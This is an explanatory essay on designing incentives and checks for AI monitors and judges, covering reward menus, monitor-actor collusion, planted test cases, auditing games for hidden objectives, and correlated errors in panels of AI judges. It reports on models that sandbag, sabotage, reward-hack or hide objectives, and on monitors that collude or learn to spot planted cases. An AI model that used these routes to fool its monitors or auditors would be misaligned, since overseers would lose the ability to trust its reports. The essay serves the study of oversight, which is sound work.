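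Small lies don't benefit the monitor either. If it understates the bias by a small amount δ, ordinary purchases move towards its ideal, and it gains about 2*w*δ, or 0.2δ when *w* is 0.1. But the actor now buys 1.8 in a fraction δ of cases, and the monitor loses about 0.48δ from this. The gain is proportional to the monitor's bias, while the loss depends mainly on how far away the extreme action is. The treasurer therefore needs only an upper limit on the size of *w*, and an extreme action distant enough for that limit. If the limit is *W* and the larger extreme action is *E*, the condition is (*E* − 1)² > 2*EW*, which for *E* = 1.8 allows any *W* below 0.178. An honest report is then the single best choice for every monitor within the limit.

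The treasurer also needs to know which biases the actor might have, but not how likely each one is. She can get a better guarantee than Carroll's principal because she knows much more, including the exact form of both the actor's and the monitor's preferences.

If her limit is wrong, the results get worse gradually at first. The table shows what different monitors would report about an actor with a bias of 0.3 when the extreme actions are still 1.8 and −0.8.

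| Monitor's bias | Reported bias | Purchases of 1.8 | Treasurer's loss with the menu | Her loss if the monitor sets any rewards it likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | never | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 2% of days | 0.014 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 11% of days | 0.092 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 29% of days | 0.32 | 0.25 |

A monitor with a bias of 0.2 is outside the limit, but the treasurer is still better off with the menu than without it. With a bias of 0.5, the menu costs her almost four times as much as rejecting the actor altogether and buying 0.5 every day. The menu therefore protects against a monitor whose aims are somewhat off, but a monitor that wanted to harm the company could use the menu to do so.

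### Mistakes about the actor

So far the monitor has known the actor's bias exactly. If it instead misjudges the bias by 0.05 in either direction but still reports honestly, the actor takes an extreme action on 5 percent of days and the treasurer loses 0.036. If the same monitor could set any rewards, she would lose only 0.0125, with *w* = 0.1 and errors equally likely in both directions.

The extreme actions punish an honest mistake as severely as a lie, because the actor responds to the report regardless of the reason for it. An error of 0.015 is enough to eliminate the menu's advantage over a monitor with *w* = 0.1 and a free choice of rewards. With the mildest extreme actions that still work for a bias of 0.1, it takes an error of about 0.03. A smaller bonus would leave some room for error, but the monitor could then understate its bias by the same margin without consequences.

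The actor also has to respond to rewards exactly as the treasurer expects. Suppose it cares about them 10 percent more than she thinks. After an honest report that its bias is 0.3, the charge then overcorrects, the bonus is worth more to the actor than she intended, and the actor takes an extreme action on about 8 percent of days.

Helen Qu, a research fellow at the Flatiron Institute, questions whether it is reasonable to assume that AI systems respond to incentives in this way, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports "Reverse Game Theory" Push to Keep AI Agents* (2026), a summary of the magazine's article. In the same article, Morris agrees that AI systems are not rational and calls them "just algorithms at work", but argues that treating them as rational is useful if it helps to predict and control what they do. He and his co-authors suggest that an AI system's preferences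 can be seen as whatever its training has rewarded. They also cite evidence that language models' choices often pass economists' tests of consistency and that larger models choose more consistently, though they concede that measured preferences can depend on the prompt.

This reasonably supports using the model to predict the direction in which a reward will push an AI system. The menu requires more than the direction, since its bonus is set exactly at the point where an honestly reported actor is about to be tempted. An actor may also misunderstand its surroundings. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) considers an agent whose beliefs about its environment are wrong in ways the principal does not know, and warns that a principal who ignores this may offer a poor contract or one the agent rejects. It proposes estimating those beliefs from a finite list of candidates, and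 the treasurer would have to do something similar for preferences.

Bergemann and colleagues offer proofs and stylized examples but no experiment. The closest experiment they discuss is the debate training by Kenton and colleagues, in which the critic does not choose from a menu of rewards, so the training's success is not evidence that the menu works. A test would have to show that a monitor model picks the honest schedule because it foresees what a stronger model will do under the other schedules. It would also need a task where the size of an action is as easy to measure as an amount of currency. For a piece of software or a research report, it is not obvious what number the charge should apply to.

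### Using two actors instead of a monitor

Bergemann and colleagues also show how a designer can correct biases without anyone diagnosing them. Suppose the treasurer employs two actors, each of which knows θ and makes its own purchase. She wants both purchases to be right. She knows neither bias, but she knows a curve that links them, so she could work out either one from the other. The curve slopes downwards and passes through the origin, so the two biases have opposite signs.

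The simplest case is equal and opposite biases, such as 0.3 and −0.3. Without a penalty, each actor misses θ by 0.3, and the treasurer's combined loss is 0.18. If she charges each actor 4.5 times the squared difference between their purchases, each misses by only 0.03, and her combined loss falls to 0.0018. Larger penalties bring both purchases as close to θ as she likes.

A plain penalty for disagreement works here because the two biases cancel. If they were 0.3 and −0.6, a large penalty would lead both actors to buy about θ − 0.15, which is the wrong amount. The paper's general scheme avoids this by leaving a small gap between the two purchases, proportional to the gap between the biases. Together with the curve, this gap identifies both biases, and the scheme adjusts each actor's reward to offset that actor's bias. The actors do not report anything, unlike in the same paper's peer-scoring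 scheme, and the game provably has only one equilibrium.

This argument depends mainly on the biases lying on a known curve. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to couple rewards when the biases do not, which is surely the usual case. An actor and its partner could also have the same bias. If both want to buy 0.3 too much, they never disagree, so a penalty for disagreement changes nothing. Two models with similar training may well share a bias.

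### Keeping the threat credible

If the monitor reports honestly, nobody takes an extreme action, so the treasurer never has to carry out her threat. But the threat works only if the monitor believes the treasurer would let the actor buy 1.8 million. When the time came, she would much rather block the order. If she did, the actor would have to settle for buying 1 million, and the monitor could understate the bias with almost no penalty. A company might tolerate an absurd currency purchase, but a hospital could hardly let an AI system give a patient nearly twice the highest sensible dose to keep a monitor honest.

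A developer could avoid the real-world damage by using the menu only in simulated tasks during training. But this would work only if the monitor cared as much about what happens in the simulation as about real purchases, and it might not if it could tell the difference.

Commitment does not always help in this kind of problem. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) studies "cheap talk", where sending a message does not itself affect the sender's payoff, and judges a mechanism by its worst equilibrium in which some information gets through. By this standard, a fully committed principal does no better than one who never communicates with the agent, while a partly committed one can do better. The menu avoids this difficulty because each monitor within the limit has only one best choice, but that choice depends on the treasurer keeping her word.

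The treasurer will find it harder to keep her word when circumstances change. Knowledge Problem's *What transactive energy already knows*, an economist's commentary on the paper, objects that the paper's model fixes the designer's beliefs and doesn't settle who may change the rules. Its counterexample is a type of electricity market where household devices submit bids, the price adjusts every few minutes, and an operator can revise the rules. The objection is fair, since a treasurer who learns that her limit on *w* was too low ought to replace the menu. But an institution that can easily rewrite its rules can also cancel an extreme purchase at the last moment, and the monitor will take this into account.

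Bergemann and colleagues note that their model covers a single round and call for work on longer relationships. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends their framework so that an AI system's behaviour can affect its later permissions. A designer who can withdraw future permissions may have less need to threaten extreme actions. However, Tian's designer still commits in advance to how the rules will respond to every history, and the model treats monitoring as a technology that produces evidence and has no aims of its own.

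Finally, the monitor and the actor must not make a deal. Suppose the monitor with *w* = 0.1 reports 0.2 instead of 0.3, and the actor promises never to buy 1.8. The monitor gets its ideal purchase on nine mornings out of ten and something close to it on the tenth. The actor pays a lower charge and buys an amount closer to its own ideal. The actor loses at most 0.16 on any morning by keeping the promise, and loses nothing on most mornings. The treasurer loses about 0.009, nearly as much as if the monitor had set the rewards freely.

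The computer scientist Elad Hazan proposes that models take turns solving tasks and auditing each other, and he also accepts that they might collude. According to Newsroom America, his answer is to reward auditors well enough and to audit the auditors too. The treasurer's monitor has no reward she could raise, and a second monitor would help only if it did not join the collusion. Bergemann and colleagues mostly require only that honest behaviour be one possible equilibrium, and leave rules that would also deter collusion to future work.

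## Testing the monitor with planted cases

Hazan's answer to collusion was to audit the auditors, but then somebody has to check the second set of auditors. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), takes this question from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it pointless to put a wife under guard because her husband could not trust the guards. Guards for the guards would need guards of their own, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

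Hurwicz also rejects the idea that an equilibrium is self-enforcing, because economists usually consider only the strategies that the rules allow. When one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the second child could grab both pieces, so a parent has to stay to enforce the rules.

Hurwicz's lecture suggests several ways out of the regress. Some people in authority are honest and care about the rules, and voters can dismiss officials who tolerate corruption. Three guards can watch each other in a circle, though this works only if being watched is enough to keep a guard honest. Hurwicz also describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting operation. Those officials wanted promotion and feared blame, so they had selfish reasons to catch the culprits.

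### Money missing from the till

A sting can also be part of an ordinary employment contract. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) considers monitors who must make an effort to observe anything and whose observations nobody else can see. The monitor in the treasurer's menu, by contrast, learned the actor's bias without effort. In the paper's opening example, a restaurant owner employs a bookkeeper to count the till each night and report whether the money matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a shortage, he will report one every night without counting. A bonus for reporting a match fails in the same way. If she pays a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count.

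In Rahman's solution, the owner secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays the bookkeeper only if he reports a shortage, and on all other nights only if he does not. He has to count the money to find out which report will earn his wage.

A simplified calculation, which is not Rahman's, shows how much she must pay. Suppose counting takes the bookkeeper $10 worth of effort, she takes money on 5 percent of nights, and the till is otherwise always right. If he never counts and always reports that nothing is missing, he is right 95 percent of the time. If every correct report earns *W*, he averages 0.95*W* a night without counting and *W* − 10 with counting. Counting is worthwhile only if 0.05*W* is at least 10, so *W* must be at least $200.

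That is a lot of money for $10 of effort, and the owner can pay much less on average by rewarding the two correct reports differently, as Rahman's contract does. A correct report of a shortage must still earn $200, but a correct all-clear needs to earn only $10.53. A bookkeeper who always gives the all-clear then averages 0.95 × 10.53 = $10, and one who always reports a shortage averages 0.05 × 200 = $10. One who counts averages $20, or $10 after his effort, which is as much as he would get without counting, so he is just willing to count.

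| Nights with money taken | Pay for correctly reporting a shortage | Pay for a correct all-clear | Average pay if he counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 | $10.53 | $20 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10.10 | $20 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $10.01 | $20 |

Planting cases less often raises the largest single payment but not the average wage. An owner who can pay at most $500 for one report has to take money on at least 2 percent of nights.

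### A worker with secret orders to shirk

Rahman's main model has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson, who can find out whether Friday is working but would rather rest. The owner usually asks Friday to work but occasionally, in secret, asks him to shirk. Robinson is paid only if his report matches what she asked Friday to do. He does not know the instruction and can learn it only by watching Friday. Friday is paid only if the owner asked him to work and Robinson reports that he did.

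The owner would ideally have Friday work every day and Robinson never watch, since watching produces nothing, but she cannot have exactly that. If Robinson never watches, Friday's pay cannot depend on his effort, so he shirks. If Friday works every day, Robinson knows the correct report in advance and has no reason to watch. But she can have Friday work on 99 percent of days, or 99.9 percent, while Robinson watches on very few. Rahman calls an outcome virtually enforceable if contracts can bring behaviour as close to it as the owner likes. Getting closer requires ever larger payments, as with the till.

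Rahman also proves that such contracts exist, whatever the participants' preferences, exactly when every departure from the desired behaviour is detectable. A departure is detectable if the other participants could do something, perhaps only occasionally, that would make it change the probabilities of the reports. Different actions may expose different departures. If Robinson rests and always reports "working", he is exposed on a day when Friday shirks, and if he always reports "shirking" instead, he is exposed on a day when Friday works.

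Rahman stops the regress by arguing that departures from monitoring need not be detectable. Suppose Robinson discovers a lazier way to watch Friday. If it changes the pattern of his reports, the owner can use his pay to discourage it. If it doesn't, she learns as much about Friday from them as before and has no reason to care. The same argument applies to any still lazier method, and if the number of possible actions is finite, the sequence ends. Rahman concluded in a 2009 draft that "nobody needs to monitor the monitor".

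The condition can fail. In one example, Friday can also play solitaire, which he likes at least as much as working. Robinson cannot tell solitaire from work even when he watches. No contract can then produce the outcome the owner wants, or anything close to it. The same problem arises when an AI system's bad answers look right to a careful monitor. Rahman's contract gives the monitor reasons to look and to report honestly, but it cannot make the monitor able to tell bad answers from good ones.

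Planted cases can at least measure competence if they resemble the failures that matter. Rahman points out that the owner could avoid losing Friday's work by asking him to do something harmless, such as change the colour of his socks, instead of to shirk. If Robinson reports the right colour, he must have looked, but he might still be unable to recognize shirking.

### Guns in suitcases

Many airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage and record how many the screeners catch. Rahman mentions this practice, along with inspectors who smuggle weapons through checkpoints and police departments that drop wallets of marked money near patrol officers.

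People miss rare things even when they are trying to find them, and Rahman's model leaves this out. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects in each image and become less willing to report a target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates in real work as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners.

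Planted images make targets more common, so they might improve detection as well as measure it, but the evidence is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people notice rare targets, including adding frequent targets of another kind. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, worked, and they also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Pay helps somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than its reward. A $1,000 payment for finding something that turns up once in a hundred cases may therefore work less well on a tired human than on Rahman's bookkeeper.

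Judging one person also takes many planted cases. A screener who catches 40 of 50 planted weapons has a true catch rate between about 67 and 89 percent. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends pooling data and using a large library of images that represent the items screeners need to find.

Companies that pay people to label data use the same method. Rahman gives the example of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where workers who check image quality receive an occasional image whose quality is already known. Ten yes-or-no questions of this kind separate guessers from careful workers quite well. If the company allows up to two mistakes, a worker who guesses has about a 5 percent chance of passing, and one who is right 90 percent of the time has a 93 percent chance.

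Researchers have started to check AI auditors this way too. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) used AI models from three companies to look for cheating in the logs of AI research agents. It tested them on five runs known to contain cheating, and people also inspected 15 audit reports from the main experiments and agreed with every verdict. Models from all three companies reliably caught the obvious cheating. But five known cases are very few, and an auditor that misses 45 percent of such cases would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

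### Searching a model for a hidden objective

A more demanding test is to plant a flaw in the AI system itself. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective, a form of reward hacking, and to conceal it. Four teams then searched the model for the objective without knowing what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

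A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic therefore gave the same model to an AI auditor, which could start afresh repeatedly. Single runs found the planted objective 13 percent of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first idea, and combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42 percent. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so these figures may be somewhat inflated.

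Sheshadri and colleagues extended the method to 56 models with 14 different planted behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or secretly favouring Russian interests. Their AI auditor investigated each model 16 times and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, in which another model wrote many openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 percent. With chat alone, the auditor noticed an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

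These percentages help interpret an audit that finds nothing. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model has a hidden flaw at 10 percent, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds half of such flaws, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5 percent. If the auditor finds 22 percent of them, the chance is still about 8 percent.

But all 56 models had a planted flaw, so the experiment could not show how often the auditor would accuse a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models for this reason. Two of its five models sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The other three were decoys, some with odd habits such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the human auditors had classified one model correctly. They suspected all three decoys and said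 they were confident that only one model should be deployed, but that model was a sandbagger. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

The auditor did much better in a later game, partly because the sabotaging models did less to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it, and added two harmless versions. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then classified all five models correctly within two hours.

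The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but averaging its scores over thousands of conversations hid them, because even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the most suspicious conversations, so the perfect score was not a good reason to let the agent work alone.

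### When planted cases look different

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model to have one specific flaw changes a small and recognizable part of its internal workings, whereas a flaw that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. In their tests, the auditor's success depended heavily on how the flaw was planted. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group a real flaw would resemble. Planted flaws may also be harder to find than real ones, since Taylor and colleagues note that models deliberately trained to sandbag may be harder to detect than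 models that learn to do it by accident.

An auditor's results also depend on what it is given to work with. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had AI auditors invent coding tasks that might tempt other models to cheat, and a panel of AI judges scored the results for cheating from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of auditor and model, and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairings showed almost no cheating with or without the codebase. Giving the auditor records of the model's earlier behaviour raised the scores in all four pairings, but a short description of the test that had produced those records had most of the same effect. An auditor's success rate on planted flaws may therefore not carry over to an audit with different instructions.

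A monitor that can recognize planted cases is worse still, because Rahman's contract then pays it to ignore real ones. Suppose the restaurant owner always takes exactly $100, and one night the till is short by $37. The bookkeeper knows that she did not take the money, so he will earn his wage only if he gives an all-clear. If he cannot tell the two kinds of shortage apart, he will usually report both. When both correct reports pay the same, he will do this only if planted shortages are more common than real ones. With the $200 and $10.53 payments, planted shortages can be rarer than real ones, because he earns much more for reporting a planted shortage than for a correct all-clear. The owner could also count the till herself whenever he reports a shortage she did not cause, and pay him if he is right.

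### Friday tells Robinson

Friday can tell Robinson what the owner asked him to do. Robinson then gives the correct report without watching, and neither has to make an effort. Rahman concedes this weakness. Different payments can remove Friday's reason to volunteer the truth, but with only these two participants, nothing stops Robinson from buying the information.

The restaurant owner avoids the problem by taking the money herself, so no worker knows about the test. A developer could likewise insert prepared bad answers instead of asking a model to misbehave. The staff who prepare them still have to keep the test secret, and the answers must match the model's own style.

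The owner's role also has to be separate from the other two. If Robinson were the owner, he would have to pay Friday whenever he confirmed good work, so he would rather not check. If Friday were the owner, he could give himself an instruction, do the opposite, and save Robinson's wage. A company that plants the tests, supplies the AI system and pays the monitor is in much the same position as Friday would be as owner.

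An independent owner could cheat too, by lying about the instruction to avoid paying. Rahman's remedy uses a second worker. Robinson pays the workers whose effort he confirms, and if he gets one worker's instruction wrong, he pays a penalty to the other. All the payments stay among Robinson and the two workers, so the owner gains nothing by lying. But Robinson needs enough money to pay the penalties, which an AI monitor does not have.

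### Failures that nobody can plant

A planted test covers only failures that somebody can produce. In Wang's experiment, the largest Qwen judge at first accepted 16 percent of the smaller model's wrong answers and later accepted 47 percent. Because the judge was frozen, a test made from the model's early mistakes would have kept giving 16 percent, and nobody could have planted the later mistakes without knowing them in advance.

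Sabotage that resembles honest error is also hard to test for. Treutlein and colleagues expect that auditors would have to compare a model's average performance across many tasks to detect it, since no single conversation would be incriminating. They have not seen their AI agents do this well.

A developer can keep a test up to date by planting the model's latest mistakes, but only if somebody knows which answers are mistakes. Without an answer key, the best substitute may be a slow and expensive expert review. The developer could then skip the planting and send the experts a random sample of real cases, much as regulators have rechecked the work of pollution auditors. This would reveal failures nobody had thought of, as long as the experts could recognize them.

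## Combining raters when many are unreliable or hostile

A developer who is unsure about one rater can ask several and combine their answers, so no single rater decides the outcome. How much this helps depends on how often the raters make the same mistakes and whether some of them are trying to make the result wrong.

### Eleven raters and a majority vote

The mathematical case for asking several raters goes back to an essay that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose eleven raters each judge whether an answer is correct, each of them is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, which happens with probability

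Σ (from *k* = 6 to 11) C(11, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(11 − *k*) ≈ 0.75,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* raters out of eleven. With 101 such raters the figure is about 98 percent, and it approaches certainty as the panel grows. If each rater is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25 percent of the time, and larger panels do even worse. *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes by jury vote, accordingly concedes that "no mechanism whatsoever creates competence".

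The margin of a majority also affects how likely it is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that if every rater is right with probability *p*, a majority that wins by *d* votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*). When the eleven raters split six to five, their verdict is right 60 percent of the time, no better than one rater's opinion. A nine-to-two verdict is right 94 percent of the time.

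*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: there are two options, everyone votes, and all the raters are equally competent, better than chance, and judge independently. Panels of AI judges most clearly violate the independence assumption.

### What shared errors do

Suppose a rater's error on each answer has two parts, one that all the raters share and one that is the rater's own. Both vary from answer to answer, with variances *s*² and *e*². The correlation between two raters' errors is then ρ = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²). Averaging over *K* raters divides *e*² by *K* but leaves *s*² as it was. Comparing the result with the average of independent raters shows that the panel is worth

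*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

independent raters. The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula for surveys in the 1960s.

| Error correlation ρ | 3 raters are worth | 9 raters are worth | Limit for very large panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

However many raters the developer adds, the panel is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent raters, where ρ is the correlation between raters' errors. The formula is exact for averages and only approximate for majority votes. It also leaves out any shared error that is the same on every answer, because a constant error doesn't affect the correlation.

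### Panels of AI judges

Asking the same model several times adds very little. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. Taking the majority of three answers from one model reduced the paper's measure of loss by only 0.001 on average. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated answers from Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Nine answers from a MiniMax judge are therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones.

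Different models also share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies as judges. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. Over 1,000 items the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent in a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently.

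All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9 percent of the time. Ambiguous sentences alone do not explain the shared errors, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed. A model trained on the panel's verdicts could exploit these shared errors just as it could exploit a single judge's.

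Mixing model families made little difference. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the panel's worth to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Li and Hai likewise found no clear effect of family after accounting for the task and the models' abilities.

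Using models from different families helps somewhat more than rewording the question. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models selected by Amazon, each with three prompts, check whether product descriptions supported claims such as that a laptop stand was silver. Three models from different families with one prompt each were right 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for one model with three prompts. All 21 model-prompt combinations together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

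Newer models still tend to make the same errors as one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. Despite this difference in design, on the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent.

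### Whether a panel is still worth having

Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. On the first set of sentences the two were nearly level, at 72.0 and 71.8 percent, and on two others the best judge scored 6.5 and 2.5 points higher. In Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava's *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel of small models beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points. Scarinci and colleagues, however, found that their full panel beat every individual judge, although its errors were about as correlated as those of Kohli's panel. Correlation alone therefore doesn't determine whether a panel beats its best judge, since in a majority vote weaker judges can also outvote one that is much better.

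But a developer without an answer key doesn't know which judge is best. The average member of Kohli's panel was right 67.5 percent of the time on the first set, so the majority vote gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random. That is a reasonable argument for using a panel, and for keeping it small, since the first five judges provided 90 percent of the independence that all nine did.

Cleverer ways of counting the votes did not help much. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, and a standard method that infers each judge's error rates from how the judges agree. At best, these methods closed 11 percent of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. When nine judges make the same mistake, no set of weights can recover the right answer from their votes.

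Changing the number of votes needed for approval can be more useful. If accepting a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one, a panel should require more than a bare majority. Li and Hai estimated the best thresholds on half of their items and tested them on the other half. Average loss was 60.3 under majority voting, 52.5 with thresholds that assumed independent errors, and 50.8 with thresholds that accounted for the measured correlations. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering how much harm each kind of mistake does.

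Their model also implies a minimum error rate, even for very large panels. It treats each judge's vote as the result of a hidden score, part of which is common to all judges. The correlation between these scores was about 0.6 for models from different families, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 between votes, close to Kohli's figure. If each judge is right 80 percent of the time, an infinitely large panel with this correlation is still wrong about 14 percent of the time.

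People seem to make more varied mistakes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the same material. That comparison favours people somewhat, because the annotators' own majority defined the correct answers.

### The median and a hostile minority

The raters discussed so far make mistakes, but not deliberately. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) proves that if scores are unbounded, a single corrupted judge can shift a panel's average score by any amount, however many honest judges there are.

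Ratings can be corrupted by accident. For instance, if a judge's output is garbled, the software that reads it may record a score of zero. Acharya and colleagues found that, averaged over 13 judges, this happened in 0.6 percent of cases on one benchmark and 3.4 percent on another. For the smallest judge, it happened on 33 percent of one set of multilingual prompts.

As long as most raters are honest, the median, or middle score, stays within the range of the honest scores. Suppose at most six of thirteen raters are hostile. For the median to be higher than every honest score, the seven highest scores would all have to come from hostile raters, and there are not enough of them. If most raters are hostile, they can set the median to any score they like.

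Keeping the combined score within the range of honest scores is useful only if that range is narrow. Suppose nine honest raters on a ten-point scale give scores of 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and four hostile raters all give 10. The median stays at 5, while the average rises from 5 to about 6.5. If the honest raters had instead given every score from 1 to 9, the average would still have risen from 5 to about 6.5, but the median would have risen from 5 to 7. On a bounded scale, the median can therefore be a worse choice than the average when honest raters disagree widely.

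One compromise, familiar from sports judging, is to discard the extreme scores and average the rest. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study experts who each report one of two signals, "high" or "low", about an uncertain event. With at most *k* hostile experts, the best worst-case forecast comes from dropping the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and averaging the others. This holds when the loss is proportional to the size of the error, the honest experts are equally accurate, and the hostile share is small enough. The harm hostile experts do depends on their share of the panel, not on its size. The designer has to know *k* to use this method, but not to use the median.

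### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters may exaggerate their answers to make the system suit them, even if they are neither careless nor hostile. Suppose five people say how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. If the developer uses the average, the setting is 5.4. The person who prefers 9 can raise it to 5.6 by answering 10, and the person who prefers 2 has a similar reason to answer 0.

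With the median, the setting is 5. If the person who prefers 9 answers 10 instead, the median doesn't change. They can move it only by answering less than 5, which lowers it. Nobody else can gain by lying either. This requires single-peaked preferences: each person has one favourite setting and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. Honest answers are then a dominant strategy, so economists call the rule strategyproof.

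According to *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026), Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that, among rules that treat everyone alike and never pick a setting when another would suit someone better and no one worse, essentially only medians and their generalizations have this property. The generalizations add fixed votes chosen by the designer before taking the median.

The result depends on people caring about the final setting. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), each labeler instead wants the system to adopt their own report. Using the median then gives labelers a reason to guess what the middle report will be, and in equilibrium they all report the same number.

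Most AI systems have more than one setting. A developer can set each one to the median of the raters' preferred values. No rater can then gain by lying alone, but the combination of medians may please no one. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) gives an example with three people whose ideal settings are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the numbers are each project's share of a budget, each person wants to spend everything on a different project, but the separate medians give every project nothing. A group of raters can also gain by lying together.

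The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, gives each project a third. Acharya and colleagues prefer it for panels of AI judges because it is sensitive to combinations of scores that look normal individually but odd together. But it is not strategyproof. According to *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020), when there are two settings, the only continuous strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike take a separate median for each setting, possibly with fixed votes added. A developer therefore has to decide whether to worry more about raters exaggerating or malfunctioning.

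### Strategyproof learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an algorithm infers what people value from the responses they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that labelers can manipulate this process too.

One of their examples has two labelers and two possible responses. In a version with invented details, the first labeler cares only about brevity and the second only about politeness. Response A scores ½ on both, and response B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on politeness. If both labelers answer honestly, A's total is ½ + ½ = 1 and B's is ¾, so the algorithm picks A. Now suppose the first labeler answers as if she disliked politeness as much as she likes brevity. Her answers imply that A is worth ½ − ½ = 0 to her, so A's total falls to ½ while B's stays at ¾. The algorithm then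 picks B, which raises her true benefit from ½ to ¾ and lowers the second labeler's from ½ to 0.

In the worst case, a single strategic labeler can destroy almost all the value of an existing method, even with unlimited data. She pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, which gives her answers more weight.

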